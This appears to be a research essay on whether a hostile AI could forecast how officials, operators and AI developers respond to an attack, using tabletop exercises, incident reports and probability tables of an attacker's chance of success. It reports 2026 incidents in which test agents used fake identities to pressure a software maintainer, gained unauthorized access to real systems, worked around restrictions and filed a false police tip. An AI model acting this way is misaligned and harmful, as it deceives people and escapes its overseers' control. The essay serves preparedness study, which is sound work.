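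AISI has published one of the most detailed accounts of a response, in this case to agents it was testing. On July 28, 2026, its monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began to investigate within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, up to three days before the response started.

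AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations without being told to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm.

In the most serious case, an agent researched the maintainers of a public software project and used fake identities to press one of them to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. This single failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability to predict people, since an attacker might correctly judge that a trick will probably fail and try it anyway. AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed the people were real.

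A member of the public also became suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI says that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. Such a defense is hard to predict because one unusually careful person can be enough to stop an attack.

### Officials facing a hostile AI

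Regulators follow published laws, so a model can learn from them who has to report an incident and by when. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These deadlines don't determine what officials will do once they receive the report.

Governments also hold classified plans, but they may have no plan at all for some questions. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that researchers have extensively studied how to prevent a loss of control over AI, but that very little work covers what to do afterward. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend ways for governments and developers to prepare for such an emergency. A model can learn from this advice what experts want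 governments to do, but governments may act differently.

Exercises provide the most direct evidence of how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four that the research organization RAND ran in 2025. In total, 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

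At first, the players didn't know who was responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

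The participants saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it. To forecast such a decision, a model would first have to predict what officials will believe about the attack. Their beliefs depend on early evidence, which may be wrong or incomplete.

The players agreed more in the second half of the exercise, after they learned that AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world. All four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and all four wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought this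 would make the damage worse.

All four groups also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted the government could do it. A model that forecasts from officials' stated preferences might therefore predict a shutdown that nobody could carry out.

Smith and colleagues describe the main themes of the discussions but don't count how many people favored each option, so readers can't calculate how often the groups agreed. The exercises lasted two hours, and the designers made small changes to the scenario between them. According to Girven, RAND had run a larger set of such exercises by October 2025, with 52 sessions covering nine scenarios. If RAND's notes recorded each group's decisions in a standard form, researchers could test a model's predictions against them, much as Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts in a wargame.

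*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Fifteen to twenty senior officials took part in each. They had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. In *Infinite Potential*, by contrast, the deaths made it obvious that there was an emergency.

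The officials also depended on the model's developer for information about its risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Public laws would help a language model identify the officials' options, but uncertainty and political embarrassment caused the delay. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company.

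Officials may also change their rules during a crisis. In a US Army exercise covered by Breaking Defense, an adversary's AI attacked repeatedly, adapting to the Army's defenses. Brandon Pugh, an adviser to the Army secretary, suggested afterward that the right degree of human involvement might depend on the situation, because the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. A model trained only on peacetime responses might therefore wrongly predict that a human would approve each step during a conflict.

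### How fast have governments acted?

In real AI incidents, even quick regulators have usually taken days or weeks to act. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' information. That October, California suspended Cruise's driverless car permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Neither case was an attack, and in both the regulator knew which company to deal with.

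The British government took about three weeks to react to Zero Energy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and when the results came out on December 1, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their defenses. The Centre was responding to a test result, which was less urgent than an attack would be.

If an attack lasted only a few hours, as the fastest run on Zero Energy did, regulators working at these speeds would respond only after it ended. An attacker would gain little from predicting them, unless it also cared about the investigation and new rules that followed.

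But officials who control a system directly can act within minutes. On September 11, 2001, the US aviation regulator ordered every aircraft in the country to land less than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. The 9/11 Commission's report calls the order unprecedented. Ben Sliney, who gave it, was on his first day as national operations manager. A forecaster would have had no earlier order like it, and no record of Sliney in the job, to base a prediction on.

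### Operators and the incidents of 2026

Operators run the systems that an attacking AI would use or damage, from pipelines and hospitals to websites and AI models. A language model can read operators' safety rules, manuals and accounts of past failures, but it is less likely to have information about which backups no longer work or who can authorize a shutdown outside working hours.

The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, shows that an operator's response can surprise human attackers. According to its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate, staff found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. and had shut down the whole pipeline by 6:10. The criminals had locked the company's business computers, and the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution. The criminals later announced that they wanted money and did not intend to cause problems for society,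 which suggests they hadn't expected the shutdown. The training data of current models includes accounts of this case, so they would be more likely to predict a precautionary shutdown in a similar attack.

AI developers are also operators, and in 2026 several had to respond to actions by their own models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorized access to real systems during safety tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

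Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company later introduced to watch for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. An attacker would therefore have to predict how the program will respond as well as how people will.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These were not attacks, and Anthropic described their impact as minimal.

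In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This delay is a poor guide to how long an attack would go unnoticed, because a false tip in a spam folder disrupts nothing. An attack that shut down a police database would get attention within minutes. The case is better evidence about quiet preparation for an attack, which may also cause no visible damage. But the two months include the time taken to report the tip as well as to detect it, so they don't show how long Anthropic was unaware of it.

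Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its own incident, AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened its internet controls and added real-time monitoring. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work about two months after the incident. A forecaster who used AISI's response to predict Anthropic's would have correctly expected Anthropic to restrict its tests, but might have expected it to restrict far fewer of them.

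## Would prediction be enough, or would an attacking AI have to learn as it went?

Whether prediction would be enough depends mainly on how many forecasts have to be right and whether the attacker can recover from a wrong one. An AI whose forecasts were each right 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Even without further training, a model could improve its odds by reading about what the defenders had done and changing its plan, but current models adapt this way less reliably as tasks get longer.

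### Has training already covered the defenders?

One view is that a model wouldn't need to learn much during an attack, because its pretraining data already described the procedures defenders follow. Nobody seems to have made this argument at length in print, but people have made similar ones about other kinds of work.

The closest argument is in a comment on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post in which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models can't keep learning as people do. The commenter, Alex, replies that AIs may not need to, because training has already taught them so much. Alex was talking about AI research, where statistics and computer science already supply most of the concepts a researcher needs, but the same could be true of security. A new kind of attack would still set off alerts, and the defenders would still have to contain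 it and restore their systems. Instructions that Manning and Horton fitted to one game also improved predictions in games nobody had played before, which gives this argument some support.

The strongest claim of this kind is about AI far more capable than people. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI able to kill everyone is not the sort that "makes clumsy mistakes", so people would not get to learn from a failed first attempt. This is close to true by definition, because an AI that badly misjudged its opponents wouldn't count as superintelligent. The claim leaves open whether reading about defenders is enough to make an AI that good at predicting them.

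The argument from routines is weakest for decisions that have no routine, and these include some of the most important. According to Somani and colleagues, no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Researchers have started to publish plans, which will be available to future models. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses to a hostile AI into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the most severe includes shutting down power supplies despite catastrophic side effects. A model with access to this plan could list the options, but could not predict from it which one a frightened government would choose, or when.

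Predicting a response doesn't always help an attacking AI. Gruetzemacher recommends defenses that rely on physical and mathematical limits, such as energy infrastructure that people can shut down by hand. The AI could predict the shutdown perfectly and still be unable to prevent it.

### Would a first attack be too new to predict?

The opposite view is that reading can't prepare a model for the first serious attack by an AI, because nobody has yet responded to one. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that an AI planning a takeover would have to forecast "the inherently unpredictable responses of human beings", and that it could learn much of what it needed to know only through large experiments, which might expose it.

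titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, illustrates the problem with a simple simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need. The right answer is 10, and their estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Each AI attacks when it thinks it is ready, so the first attack comes from the one with the lowest estimate, usually after about four years. With ten AIs, the first attack usually comes after about seven and a half years. With three, there is a decent chance that it comes on time.

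The same selection would apply to forecasts of defenders' behavior. The first AI to risk everything on its predictions would probably be one that overrated them, so the average accuracy of AI systems could be a poor guide to that of the first attacker. But the simulation assumes that each AI errs independently, whereas a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and attack early or late together. titotal also accepts that some AIs might wait until they were almost certain of winning.

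In *The bullseye framework*, titotal adds that AI will probably be flawed at tasks its developers didn't build it for, including conquering the planet. A commenter replies that developers will train AI in many of the skills involved, such as strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants. That is plausible for the individual skills, but less convincing for combining them against opponents who are trying to stop the AI, because it would have little opportunity to practice doing so.

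Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's exercises thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce a response plan. If they were right, there was no such plan for a model to learn from. But the players also identified "no-regret" options, which they would take whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Part of the response to an unprecedented attack may therefore be fairly easy to predict, even when officials disagree about the rest.

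The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. A forecast based on how officials handle ordinary incidents could therefore underestimate how aggressively they would respond.

### Does the model need to change its weights?

Some people think the question matters less than it seems, because a frozen model can follow events through its input. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument about AI in general in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". An input of a million words or word fragments can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thought that perhaps all of the safety problems he had written about could arise without continual learning, in which a model retains what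 it learns while in use.

Patel objected that AI does well at programming because the code itself records what a new employee would need to learn, and that few other jobs have such a record. Amodei answered that programming shows how reading can replace months of learning when the record exists. In an attack, whether reading could replace learning along the way would depend on how much of the defenders' response anyone writes down where the AI can read it. A security team may log each step it takes, but the AI would have no record of an official changing her mind on the way to a meeting.

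*Perspectives on continual learning* collects similar opinions from the same month. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected information in the input and files of written skills to be "plenty good enough". The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought continual learning might add little as long as companies release smarter models every few months. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI that had escaped its developer, because nobody would be sending it new weights.

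The same article reports a survey of a small group of AI safety researchers, who agreed on very little. Five of the seven who answered saw a less than 50% chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would probably be a continual learner. If they are right, the most dangerous attackers might keep learning after deployment.

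The question may also matter less because some plans might depend very little on how defenders respond. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which the players shut down a hostile AI around the world and still concluded that they had lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a copy was beyond their reach. The AI needed governments to be slow, but it didn't need to predict whether they would agree to a shutdown. However, the players judged the outcome by discussing what such an AI could probably do, so the exercise is evidence of what well-informed people believe about a superintelligent AI, and only weak evidence of what would happen.

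An AI would also need to know that a plan would survive any response, which means forecasting everything the defenders might do. In the earlier example of one guard and two sites, the attacker could ignore the guard's choices because it knew every possible move and what each was worth. Gruetzemacher argues that credible plans for containing an AI would deter it by making a takeover harder to plan. Better preparation would therefore leave fewer plans that work whatever the defenders do.

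### How well can notes replace learning?

Models with frozen weights can improve a great deal by reading about their own mistakes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 97 tasks four times each. Without a memory, its results stayed flat. When it received written instructions drawn from feedback on earlier attempts, it went from solving 26 tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth. With the instructions, it solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved without them.

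This is good evidence that a model can learn without changing its weights, but the test gave it feedback and let it retry the same tasks. An attacker would rarely get to repeat a step under the same conditions, because a failed attempt could change what the defenders did next.

Written records can also keep a long project on course. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that kept its plans, instructions and reviews in files outside the model. When the project moved to different software, nearly all these records remained usable. This single project shows the approach can work, but it doesn't show how often.

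Saving information to files doesn't fully make up for being able to take in less at once. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks. Both could save files, but one could take in a million tokens (words or word fragments) at once and the other 200,000. The version with the larger limit was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and still 4.4 points ahead after 12.

When the input fills up, the surrounding software has to shorten it, usually by summarizing older material. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that frozen agents completed fewer tasks as the space for their history shrank. The decline was sharper on longer tasks, even though the agents could look up the missing facts again. An attacker often couldn't look them up again, because a conversation between defenders happens only once. *Continual Learning in Transition*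 (2026) adds that an agent's mistakes can compound over a long task. For example, a wrong note about who is in charge could distort every later forecast that relied on it.

New information can also make a model worse at using older information that is still in its input. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned to translate two rare languages from their input, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, they forgot much of the first language after learning the second. Letting some of the weights change during use nearly restored the original performance. The models were small, so forgetting may be less of a problem for leading models.

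Byrnes's deeper objection is that a frozen model can't understand a really new subject, however good its notes are. He imagines a model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given textbooks on it. Each sentence relates one unfamiliar concept to another. A person would master the first concept and build on it over weeks or months. The model would return to the textbooks for each word it produced, with the same weights and only a fixed amount of processing. Byrnes predicts that it could never extend the subject.

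Alex replies that the model could write down a simple explanation of what it had worked out, read it back, and use it to reach the next idea. Nobody had run the experiment when they discussed it. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* leans toward Byrnes's view, because models seem to handle large amounts of interrelated new material badly.

The defenders' response to an attack would probably be much more familiar to the attacking AI than linear algebra would be to such a model. Most of it would consist of known actions in a new order, which in-context learning should handle fairly well. Byrnes also says that people need time to build new concepts. Defenders would have little time to build any during a five-hour attack. If the attack lasted months, they could develop new methods and train new staff, and if Byrnes is right, an attacker with frozen weights would fall behind.

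### Ten forecasts in a row

A plan with many steps can fail even when each forecast is good. Suppose a plan works only if the defenders respond as expected ten times in a row. If each forecast independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Accuracy of each forecast | All ten right | At least eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
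| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 97% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

It is hard to predict an institution's decisions with more than 90% accuracy, even when the institution has a long public record. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Federal Reserve correctly predicted the direction of only 78% of the Fed's decisions since September 2023.

The table assumes that the forecasts are independent, meaning that a mistake about one response doesn't change the chance of a mistake about the next. Real mistakes would probably cluster. Suppose a model's forecasts are right 99% of the time for half of all organizations and 81% of the time for the other half. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but its chance of getting all ten forecasts right is 90% for the first half and 12% for the second, or 51% on average. Clustering therefore raises the overall chance of a perfect run, but it helps a particular attacker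 only if the attacker knows which kind of organization it faces.

Predictions could also become less accurate during the attack as the defenders changed their approach. If accuracy started at 90% and fell by two percentage points with each response, the chance of predicting all ten responses correctly would be 12%.

An attacking AI does better if it sees each response before making its next move, because it can sometimes recover from a wrong forecast. If it recovers from half of its mistakes, each step fails 5% of the time instead of 10%, and it gets through all ten steps 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In-context learning helps a frozen model mainly by letting it recover this way. Resetting Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation to the Fed's actual interest rate before each meeting similarly helped it.

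But observation can't help after a mistake that ends the attack. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the defenders do something the AI never considered, and that this stops the attack. Even perfect forecasts of the ten expected responses would then give the AI only a 70% chance of success. If each forecast were 97% accurate, its chance would be 52% (0.74 × 0.7).

A plan that can survive mistakes needs much less accuracy. If each forecast is right 90% of the time, an AI that needs only eight out of ten forecasts to be right succeeds 93% of the time. This is the best argument that an attacker could manage with imperfect predictions. Defenders can apply the same reasoning by setting up several separate safeguards, any one of which is enough to stop an attack.

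### How does an attack differ from the tests?

The next table compares the conditions in which models have predicted people well with those they would face in an attack.

| Condition | Strongest finding | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average or individual | Predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with average treatment effects (Hewitt and colleagues), but 0.20 with individuals' answers (Peng and colleagues) | One unusual person could change the outcome |
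| Documented or secret | Digital twins captured 13.4% of the variation between people on policy questions, which their profiles covered well, and 0.4% on other topics (Ahn and colleagues) | Procedures are partly public, but staffing, monitoring and emergency plans are often secret |
| Repeated or unprecedented | A simulated poll was off by 2 points on presidential approval and 12.8 on awareness of a recent military strike (Morris and colleagues) | First steps may be routine, but decisions about a hostile AI would be new |
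| Passive or adaptive | A strong amateur who had learned its weakness beat a frozen Go program in over 90% of games (Wang and colleagues) | Defenders would change course and share what they learned |
| With or without fresh information | Removing a forecasting system's search tools made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (Metaculus) | Depends on what the attacker can observe, and whether it is true |

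An attack would mostly fall on the harder side of the first four rows, but not at every stage. For example, the defenders' first steps would often follow a procedure, and people following the same procedure behave more like an average than like individuals. The row on adaptation is also less one-sided than it looks, because OpenAI Five, another frozen system, won nearly all of its public games.

An attacker that could read the defenders' internal messages would know more than any forecaster in these tests, while one with no access to news would have to rely on its training. But defenders who knew an AI was reading their messages could plant false ones. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* used forged documents to take over a shop run by a model. Forecasting tournaments don't normally include anyone trying to deceive the forecasters.
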